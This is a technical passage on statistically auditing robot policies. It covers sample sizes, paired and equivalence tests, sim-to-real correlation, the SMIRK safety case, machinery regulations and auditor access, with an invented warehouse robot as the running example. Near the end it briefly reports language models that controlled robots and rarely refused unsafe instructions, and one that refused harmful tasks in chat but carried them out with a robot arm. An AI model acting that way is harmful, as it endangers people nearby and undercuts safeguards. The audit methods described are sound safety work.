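The $3/n$ rule assumes independent runs. Suppose the auditor's 300 clean runs were 30 repeats of each of ten scenes. A robot that slows once for a particular person in a particular aisle will probably do so again, so each repeat adds less information than a new scene would. The effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scene. If $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 runs are worth about 19, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14% instead of 1%. If every repeat always ends the same way, $\rho$ is 1, the runs are worth ten and the limit is 26%. The auditor can't estimate $\rho$ from a set of results without any failures, so the cautious choice is to count scenes.

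What counts as a repeat depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, notes that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Similarly, 300 runs with the same three employees would be weak evidence about a fourth employee.

Runs can also affect one another. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from the state the previous one left behind, so one misplaced part could spoil several jobs. The paper recommends either treating a whole series of jobs as one observation or correcting for the dependence, and warns that such corrections can be unreliable with only a few series.

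### Testing in pairs

An auditor can learn more from a limited number of runs by testing each scene twice and changing only one cue between runs. In simulation, both runs can share a random seed, as in the Counterfactual Memory Audit.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the warehouse robot responds to aisle lights coming on. The auditor simulates 100 scenes, each with an employee in a different place, and runs each scene twice, once with the lights coming on and once with them steady. The results below are invented.

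| | Slows with steady lights | Doesn't slow with steady lights |
|---|---|---|
| Slows when the lights come on | 80 | 10 |
| Doesn't slow when the lights come on | 2 | 8 |

The robot slowed in 90 runs when the lights came on and in 82 when they were steady. If these were two unrelated groups of runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. *McNemar's test* uses only the 12 pairs in which the outcomes differed. If the lights had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to two would be

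$$\frac{2\,(1 + 12 + 66)}{2^{12}} \approx 0.039$$

Pairing improved the precision here about as much as doubling the number of runs would have.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this design on a much larger scale, with 8,000 pairs of simulated robot-arm runs. Both runs in a pair start identically and contain the same actions until the gripper nears a chosen object. Then one run introduces a change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. All 14 policies tested did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points.

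The drop in success rate can be misleading when a model rarely succeeded to begin with. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of runs without a change, and the changes turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. MolmoAct2 had a larger drop, 13.4 points, but the changes turned only 20.8% of its successes into failures.

An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual scenes. In a separate test of 1,000 camera shifts, a policy called HiMem-WAM succeeded in 72.5% of runs without the shift and 72.6% with it. With the shift, it failed in 66 scenes where it had succeeded and succeeded in 67 where it had failed. For a warehouse robot, the equivalent would be 66 people it no longer slowed for. In the memory audit, real robot arms varied from run to run even with a shared seed, so an auditor working on hardware also needs pairs of runs in which nothing changes,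 to measure this variation.

The camera test shows how much clustering can matter. X-VLA did 15.7 points better when a mild camera shift came partway through the task than when the view was shifted from the start. The 95% interval was 12.8 to 18.6 points when the researchers treated the 1,000 cases as independent, and 10.9 to 20.8 when they allowed for the cases coming from only 40 tasks. The wider interval is about what 340 independent cases would have given.

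Some of the failures on *LIBERO-MAX* may come from changed tasks that no policy could complete. Automatic checks covered such things as visibility and collisions, but people haven't finished checking whether the tasks are feasible. The benchmark also runs only in simulation and doesn't measure safety, so a policy that knocked something over while completing its task could still count as successful.

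### When a cue seems to make no difference

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the warehouse robot and claims that vests no longer affect whether it slows for people. In an invented test, it slows for 38 of 40 people with vests and 35 of 40 without. If vests had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 43% of the time, so the manufacturer reports "no significant difference". But the 90% confidence interval for the effect of the vest runs from about −3 to 18 percentage points, so the test was too small to rule out that the robot might miss many more people without vests than with them.

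In an *equivalence test*, the manufacturer must show that any effect is small. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, say 5 points, and accepts the claim only if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and 5. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error. If the retrained robot slowed for 380 of 400 people with vests and 376 of 400 without, the interval would run from about −1.7 to 3.7 points and the robot would pass. If the robot's true rate of slowing were 95% with or without the vest, the auditor would need about 330 runs of each scene to give it an 80% chance of passing.

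The margin should reflect how many people the remaining effect could harm. A 5-point effect means one extra miss every two years if ten people without vests visit each year, but 50 extra misses a year if office staff without vests cross the warehouse 1,000 times a year.

The auditor must choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results. *LIBERO-MAX* compares two ways of cleaning up noisy camera images, and their success rates differed by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 4.0. Anyone who has seen that interval could call the methods equivalent by choosing a margin of 5 points, or avoid that conclusion by choosing 3. The researchers claimed only that the data didn't show an advantage for either method.

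Passing an equivalence test shows that the vest makes little difference in the tested scenes. The policy may still use the vest but rely on another cue, such as people's legs in the laser data, when the vest is absent. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with the other cues removed.

### Deciding before the first run

The list for the warehouse robot has nine entries. If none of them affected the robot and the auditor tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding would be $1 - 0.95^9$, or about 37%. *Holm's method*, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare policies in LIBERO-MAX, keeps that chance to at most 5%. The auditor orders the nine probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/9$, the second with $0.05/8$ and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The 0.039 for the aisle lights would not pass even if it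 were the smallest, because $0.05/9$ is about 0.0056. The auditor should still test the lights again in new scenes, because somebody might get hurt if they do affect the robot.

To show that the robot doesn't depend on any of the nine entries, the auditor needs nine equivalence tests. Holm's method isn't needed here, because a robot that depends on even one cue by more than the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing that cue's test. But if a good robot has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 13% chance of passing all nine. Raising that to 80% would take about 580 runs of each scene instead of 330.

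Before the first run, the auditor should also write down what counts as slowing, when a run is invalid and how many runs there will be. Otherwise the auditor can easily loosen the criterion from "came to a stop" to "slowed slightly" after the robot has failed to stop. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes how a team at the Toyota Research Institute fixed the numbers at 50 real and 200 simulated runs for each policy, task and condition, randomised the order of the policies and kept the evaluation blind. If the auditor later notices an unexpected pattern, they should report it as a suggestion until new runs confirm it.

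### Running and scoring hundreds of trials

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that automates much of this work. The evaluator specifies a scene, an instruction, a time limit, the number of trials and one or more ways of scoring them. Software *guards* can change or block dangerous commands before they reach the robot. The framework stores the policy's inputs and the actions it produced, so an auditor can tell whether the policy or a guard slowed the robot. Analysis programs can read these records but not alter them.

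The developers tested whether language models controlling a real two-armed robot would refuse unsafe instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Six models attempted each of four tasks 20 times. Except when told to stab a baby doll, no model refused a task more than once in 20 trials (5%), which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 22%. Testing an additional model on all four tasks took 3 to 8 hours, so 300 trials at the same pace would take roughly 11 to 30 hours.

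Leet and colleagues don't describe a way to pair scenes, choose a sample size or work out which cue a policy follows. An auditor could store a seed with each task and build a cue conflict from two tasks, but would have to supply the experimental design and the statistics.

A person or a program also has to judge every run. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 of these *verifiers*, from human observers to programs that score a robot's behaviour, and finds that the cheaper and faster a verdict is, the less it shows about whether the robot did the task properly. Studies often report a verifier's agreement with people as a single percentage, without a confidence interval or separate rates for wrongly passing and wrongly failing a run. That percentage may also not hold for other recordings. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real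 video and video generated by a model.

These errors affect the $3/n$ rule. If a verifier overlooks 20% of failures and passes all 300 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/(0.8 \times 300)$, or 1.25%, instead of 1%. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting nine measures for a verifier, including its false positives, its false negatives and the number of independent runs. They also note that policies that complete more tasks aren't safer in benchmarks that score safety separately.

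### From simulator to robot

Simulation can supply thousands of runs, but they are useful only if the robot behaves in simulation much as it does in the real world. Researchers usually check this by testing several policies in simulation and on real robots, then calculating the correlation $r$ between the two sets of success rates.

*RoboWorld* (2026) tested a model that generates the camera images a robot would receive after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) did the same with Google DeepMind's video model Veo and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) built simulated scenes resembling real ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators (REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER) with 1,115 real runs.

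| Source | Simulator | What the comparison covered | Correlation with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | RoboWorld | Eight policies | 0.989 |
| *WorldComposer* | WorldComposer | Four policies, three tasks | 0.91 |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Veo | One policy, several kinds of scene change | 0.86 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | REALM | Five policies, four kinds of change | 0.785 on average |
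| | VLA-Arena | The same | 0.725 on average |
| | SIMPLER | Five policies, three kinds of change | 0.402 on average |

The correlations behind the averages vary widely. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.987 when the researchers reworded instructions but 0.241 when they changed the appearance of the scene. SIMPLER's was only 0.086 for reworded instructions.

These figures are also uncertain because they come from so few policies. With five policies, REALM's correlation of 0.865 when objects moved has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.99. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials, so the small gap between REALM and VLA-Arena is little evidence of a real difference. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against real robots on one task with three policies. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations from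 0.483 to 0.986 for six video models, but these measure agreement with another simulator.

Simulated and real results can correlate highly even when the simulator makes large errors. Suppose three robots fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the simulator makes all three look far safer than they are. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, therefore also uses the *mean bias error*, the average difference between simulated and real success rates. For the three robots above, it is 18 percentage points. The Veo simulator erred in the safer direction, predicting lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

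A simulator used to choose between policies has to rank them correctly, but one used for an audit has to reproduce the effect that changing a cue has in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* comes closest to measuring this. Unfamiliar objects lowered performance the most on average on real robots, whereas moving the objects did so in VLA-Arena. An auditor who relied on VLA-Arena would therefore have identified the wrong weakness. Similarly, a simulator that made fluorescent fabric look duller than it is could hide the warehouse robot's dependence on vests, so the auditor should repeat some of the vest tests on the real robot.

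Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They run some scenes both in simulation and on hardware, and use the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated results:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is a simulated outcome, $Y$ a real one, $N$ the number of additional simulated runs and $n$ the number of pairs. Suppose the warehouse robot fails in 4% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired scenes, it fails in five in reality and in two in simulation, and those two are among the five. The corrected failure rate is $4\% + 6\% = 10\%$, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The 50 real runs alone also give 10%, with a margin of about 8 points. The uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of pairs,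 so more simulation can't reduce it. In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials.

### From the test site to ordinary work

A confidence interval applies only to the kinds of scene the auditor sampled. Suppose the robot fails to slow for 2% of people in bright aisles and 20% in a dim loading bay. If 90% of the tests take place in the aisles and the rest in the loading bay, the measured failure rate is 3.8%. If half of the robot's encounters with people happen in the loading bay, the rate in daily use is 11%. The auditor can correct this by weighting each area's failure rate by how often the robot meets people there, but can't estimate a rate for an area where no tests took place. A cue that is reliable at the test site may also fail in another warehouse if it depends on a feature of the site, as Polly's depended on a textureless carpet.

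The people in a test may also behave differently from those the robot meets in ordinary work. For example, an employee who is standing on a mark and knows that a supervisor is holding a stop button may not act like a visitor reading a label. Choromanski and colleagues used generated video to look for dangerous behaviour, and found that a robot told to grab a block quickly would touch a person's hand. They reproduced this with real props, but acknowledge that such props are "not fully representative".

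The result can also depend on when a change occurs during a trial. Across three policies in LIBERO-MAX, in 84 cases a policy succeeded with the original camera view and with a view shifted from the start, but failed when the view shifted partway through. A warehouse robot might similarly slow for people already standing in the aisle but miss someone who steps into it, so the auditor should test both situations.

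Observing ordinary work can't realistically replace staged tests, because at ten visitors without vests a year, it would take 30 years to collect 300 encounters. The auditor can still use the few that occur to check the staged results. If the robot slowed for 99% of people without vests in tests but doesn't slow for two of the first ten such visitors, the tests were probably unrepresentative.

### After a software update

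An update can change which cues a policy uses, so a clean record applies only to the version tested. An update may also invalidate the correction for a simulator's errors. Wan and colleagues point out that the method used by Badithela and colleagues would need a new correction if retraining changed the situations the robot gets into.

The auditor doesn't necessarily have to repeat every real trial. If $d$ is the share of scenes in which the old and new versions produce different outcomes, then

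$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

because the new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ. Suppose the old version completed 300 independent real runs without a failure, which limits $p_{\text{old}}$ to about 1%. The auditor then runs both versions in 3,000 simulated scenes of the same kinds and finds no difference in outcome, which limits $d$ to about 0.1%. The new version's failure rate is then at most about 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence, since either limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

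This works only if the simulator would reveal any difference that matters on the real robot. Some of the scenes must also be new, because the manufacturer may have trained the new version on the old tests. The auditor should still repeat the vest tests on the real robot, especially if the update was meant to fix its dependence on vests.

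## Using the evidence in a safety audit

An audit has to end in a decision, here whether the invented warehouse robot may keep working among people and under what conditions. To connect test results to such a decision, engineers write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. They start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until a test or measurement can support or overturn each claim.

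### A safety case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the manufacturer claims that the robot can safely share the aisles with people at up to 1 m/s. That claim depends on five narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors can detect people throughout the aisles | Measured sight lines and light levels; probes that find people in ordinary clothes | A corner where a rack hides people until the robot is too close to stop |
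| The robot tracks people, not vests | Cue conflicts with many people and postures; an equivalence test for vests | Failures to slow for people without vests |
| It reacts in time | Logged delays between a person's appearance and braking; braking tests on the real floor | A person for whom it brakes too late |
| The regularities it relies on hold | Site rules, visitor records, regular checks of the lighting | Staff who cross the aisles without a vest |
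| Changes trigger retesting | A log of software versions; a rule that managers report changes to the site | An update or a new dress rule that nobody reported |

The manufacturer needs all five claims to be true. If each has up to a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. The claims also depend on one another. For example, a dress rule is unnecessary if the robot tracks people whatever they wear, but if the robot relies on vests, it is safe only while everybody follows the rule.

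The auditor can check part of the claim about timing with a calculation. Let $s$ be the distance at which a stationary person comes into view, $v$ the robot's speed, $a$ its deceleration and $t_r$ the delay before it starts to brake. The robot stops in time if

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le s$$

When braking, the invented robot slows by 0.5 m/s every second, so at 1 m/s it needs 1 m to stop. If a rack hides a person until the robot is 1.5 m away, it has half a second to start braking. At 1.2 m/s, it would have only a twentieth of a second. Even at 1 m/s, a policy that recognised people perfectly would sometimes hit the person if it always finished a one-second chunk of movements before processing a new image.

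### Writing the finding

The vest test refutes the claim that the robot tracks people, because the robot slowed for only 14 of 50 employees in ordinary clothes. Suppose the auditor has since run the missing control, a bare stand, and the robot slowed in 2 of 50 runs. The finding might read as follows.

> With software version 4.2, the robot does not reliably slow for a person without a high-visibility vest. In a bright aisle, it slowed for an employee standing in ordinary clothes in 14 of 50 runs. It slowed in 50 of 50 runs when the employee wore a vest, in 46 of 50 for a vest on a stand and in 2 of 50 for the bare stand. The tests give high confidence that the vest causes most of the slowing in this scene, but low confidence in the exact failure rate, because all the runs took place at one spot. They did not cover moving people, wheelchair users or dim light. The robot should not operate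 where anyone may be without a vest. A change to the software, the camera or the speed limit requires a new test.

The finding describes what the robot did and doesn't state that it "cannot see" people without vests. The probe described earlier suggests that the robot's cameras do supply enough information about them.

The warehouse could respond by fitting every entrance with a gate that opens only for people in vests. This would keep the robot in service, but its safety would then depend on the gates. The manufacturer could retrain the policy and repeat the tests.

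A third possibility is a separate protective stop, which many industrial vehicles already have. A certified laser scanner cuts the drive whenever anything enters a zone in front of the vehicle, whatever the policy does. The scanner doesn't need to distinguish people from crates, so that part of the safety case doesn't have to show that the robot recognises people. But it can't detect somebody on a ladder who leans into the aisle above the laser plane. The zone also has to be longer than the stopping distance, which is 4 m at 2 m/s. A robot that stopped for everything within 4 m would hardly move in a busy aisle.

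### SMIRK, a published safety case

Manufacturers seldom publish safety cases, so outsiders can rarely check one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a car simulator. SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural road on a clear day, with the car driving at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

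When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly check then uses a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct images, and rejects the image if the reconstruction is poor, since this suggests that the image differs too much from the training data. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and the image passes both the anomaly check and some simple rules.

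The researchers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for learned components, which calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. They began with the requirement that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They divided this into two requirements, to recognise pedestrians and to reject unfamiliar objects, then set numerical limits. These are the results on the data they reserved for the final check.

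| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

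Two further requirements were easy to meet. The largest error in a pedestrian's position was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

The last row of the table shows why an auditor should compare results with the original wording of a requirement. The requirement is that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss. The results section allows 3% of sequences to exceed that limit instead of 1%, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK passes with 2.3%, although it fails under the original wording. One of the two percentages may be a misprint, but the manufacturer of a real car would have to establish which.

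The false detections need interpreting too. The researchers counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box around the pedestrian overlapped enough:

$$\frac{\text{area in both boxes}}{\text{area in either box}} \ge 0.5$$

About half of the detector's 330 false detections within 80 m were pyramids placed in the scene as decoys. The others were children it had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right.

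The anomaly check removed the decoys, but it also raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues justified the extra misses by arguing that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but would find it very hard to counteract needless braking. The warehouse robot has no driver, so its manufacturer couldn't use this argument.

The published counts also show which pedestrians were missed. The final data contained three human figures who had not appeared in the training data, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 13 were of the businesswoman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker. All the extra misses occurred within 50 m, where each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images because all three went through the same scenarios. The check therefore rejected the construction worker in about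 8% of his images at that range, above the 7% limit. The paper identifies children as the most troublesome group and shows that the requirements still hold for them. The overall rate of 3.2% does not reveal the worse result for the construction worker, although SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians irrespective of their appearance.

A miss in one image need not prevent braking, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. But the misses came in runs. Two or more occurred in 2.3% of five-image sequences, compared with about 0.4% if they had been independent.

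In tests of the whole system, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. Only four of the 25 scenarios included the construction worker, far too few to detect a problem that affects 8% of images.

Borg and colleagues are open about other gaps:

- SMIRK has run only in simulation, where nothing appears unless somebody adds it, so the detector has had little practice at ignoring things that aren't people.
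- Every pedestrian had the same radar signature and every decoy had another, much simpler one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results.
- SMIRK detected 84% of partly hidden pedestrians without the anomaly check and 78% with it.
- The anomaly check worked so badly at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 m.

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" concludes that SMIRK's learned component is safe in its small domain. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the final data contained more than 200,000 images but only three people, too few to generalise to all pedestrians. The decoys tested whether the system brakes for cones and spheres, but not which features of a person it relies on. An auditor would have learned more about those features from scenes with a dressed tailor's dummy or a person in a bulky costume.

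### What the rules ask about perception

Rules for vehicles and machinery differ in how thoroughly they cover perception. As of December 2026, the main ones contain the following requirements.

| Rule | Applies to | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence about causes or mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Tests in known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Analysis of the conditions that trigger poor performance |
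| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Tests of the learned component against its safety requirements | Evidence about training data and development |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Whatever tests the safety case needs | An argument that covers the weaknesses of perception |
| IEC TS 62998 | Sensors that protect people near machinery | Detection tests under stated surroundings | Little about a learned policy that uses the sensor |
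| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | No fixed perception test for control systems | Records of safety-related decisions |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | Automated road vehicles | Track tests, road tests and monitoring in service | An audit of the manufacturer's safety case |

None of these rules requires a vest test, but an auditor could justify one under several of them. The clearest basis is ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's design is insufficient for the situation. Engineers identify each hazard and the *triggering conditions* that could lead to it, test the known cases, then look for unknown ones. The warehouse robot's reliance on vests is the insufficiency, and a person without a vest in the aisle is the triggering condition. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

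ISO 21448 was written for road vehicles, but its approach also suits robots. Exponent (2026), the engineering firm that analysed the Cruise crash, gives the example of a robot in a mapped warehouse aisle. Engineers might validate it for the expected lighting, floor, traffic and distance from workers, but not for a loading dock. Exponent recommends stating such limits in the user instructions and warnings. The instructions for the invented robot would have to mention people's clothes.

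The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies more directly to a warehouse robot. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, and the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force until then. The new regulation requires manufacturers to establish the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space and record data about its safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must keep each record for a year. Logs of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. These logs would help an auditor check whether changes had led to retesting.

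Where relevant, such a machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. This requirement doesn't include a test of whether the explanation is true. A robot that displayed "person ahead" whenever it detected a vest might satisfy its operators while misleading them about what it had detected.

According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess learned safety components with self-evolving behaviour. It is unclear whether this includes a policy that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the farm machinery trade association CEMA, autonomous mobile machines must travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection, and must send information and alerts to a supervisor who can stop them. A requirement to detect obstacles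 is weaker than a requirement to recognise people, and a protective stop might meet it.

In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act so that most of the act's duties for high-risk AI would apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation rather than directly. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission must now write the AI requirements into the regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Perlo and colleagues had criticised the overlap between the two laws as confusing, and this change should reduce it.

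### Whether safe outcomes are enough

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case needs to establish what a system responds to. Some think a long enough record of safe operation is sufficient. They argue that audits are meant to prevent injuries, and that counting injuries and near misses measures this directly. A theory about which cue a network follows may be wrong, and a robot that tracks people perfectly can still brake too late. In many countries, human drivers get a licence by passing an eyesight check and a driving test, and nobody examines how they recognise a pedestrian.

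The other side replies that outcomes measure the risk only for the mixture of situations that has occurred so far. Suppose the warehouse robot meets people 10,000 times a year, only ten of whom are without vests. Let $q$ be the share without vests and $p$ the chance that the robot fails to slow for them. If it never fails for people in vests, its overall failure rate is

$$R = q\,p = 0.001 \times 0.72 = 0.00072$$

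That is about 7 failures a year, most of which probably injure nobody because the visitors step aside. If management lets office staff cross the warehouse without vests 1,000 times a year, the robot will fail to slow about 720 more times. Nobody could predict this increase from the robot's excellent record alone, but an auditor who knew about the vests could predict it before any office staff crossed.

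Those who rely on outcomes can fairly reply that the office staff changed the operating domain, and that any competent safety case would require new tests after such a change. But managers constantly change a warehouse by moving racks, replacing lamps, hiring staff and buying new trolleys, and repeating every test each time is impractical. Knowing which cues the robot uses helps them decide which changes require new tests.

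More encounters don't necessarily solve the problem either. If a hundred robots run the same policy in warehouses where everyone must wear a vest, they may record a million encounters and still provide almost no evidence about how they behave around people without vests. The robots also share the same weakness, so a company-wide change to the dress rule would make them all dangerous at the same time.

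Knowing how a mechanism works also has limits. Someone who knew how SMIRK's anomaly check works could have predicted that it might reject people who looked unlike those in its training data. The tests showed that it rejected the construction worker far more often than the child, which that person probably couldn't have predicted.

An auditor therefore needs outcomes to estimate how often the robot fails, and knowledge of its cues to judge where that estimate will stop being valid. Outcomes might well be enough for a robot in a sealed area that never changes, but few robots that work among people are in that position. The auditor of the warehouse robot could discover its reliance on vests by changing what people wore, without inspecting the network's internals.

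### How much access an auditor needs

Other questions require more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't examine a system thoroughly if they can only give it inputs and observe its outputs. With *white-box* access to the weights and activations, they can search for failures more efficiently, study how the system works and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. With *outside-the-box* access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results, they can examine how the system was built and design better tests.

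For the warehouse robot, the training data may be the most useful evidence, since the auditor can count the people without vests in it to learn what to test. Exchanging the robot's memories or masking a pathway would require access to the policy. For the vest test, the auditor needed only the robot, a place to run it and a log of its commanded speed. Because the auditor can control the physical scene, a black-box audit of a robot can reveal more than the term suggests, if the auditor already suspects the right cue.

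Developers have reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a policy from its weights, and an attacker could use them to look for weaknesses. Workplace recordings show people who never agreed to let outsiders watch them. Borg and colleagues found that companies were also highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator. The researchers removed most traces of who had contributed what, and acknowledge that this weakens their work.

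Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to address the security concerns. An auditor might work on the developer's premises, or send experiments to a secure server that returns only the results. This would suit the masking tests described earlier, since the auditor needs to see how the robot's movements change but doesn't need a copy of its weights. But it would do little about liability, because a company may fear the findings themselves.

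The law may not give a private auditor access either. Under the Machinery Regulation, the records of safety-related decisions serve only to demonstrate compliance to a national authority that has made a reasoned request. An auditor hired by the warehouse would have to negotiate access in the contract, preferably before the warehouse bought the robot.

Access will matter more as manufacturers adopt *robot foundation models*, large models such as VLAs that developers train for many tasks and often several kinds of robot. Perlo and colleagues think current rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous machines that continue to learn, and they call for mandatory testing and certification.

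In 2026, supporters of more research on these models also argued that manufacturers will fix obvious failures, such as frequently dropping plates, because they hurt sales, but have less reason to look for dangerous failures that occur in people's homes and not in standard tests. Safeguards developed for chatbots may not help. In Grover's experiment, a model refused harmful tasks when asked about them but attempted them when it controlled a robot arm.

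Speed limits, force limits and protective stops work well against collisions, whatever model controls the robot. But a kitchen robot can put a plastic bowl on a hot stove without touching anyone or exceeding any limit. To prevent that, its makers need evidence that it responds to the stove's heat and not merely to the stove's usual place in the kitchen.

The urgency of this research depends partly on how well simulated safety tests predict the behaviour of real robots. If the predictions were reliable, developers could test a general-purpose model in thousands of simulated homes before selling it. So far, simulated and real success rates have agreed closely in some comparisons and hardly at all in others.
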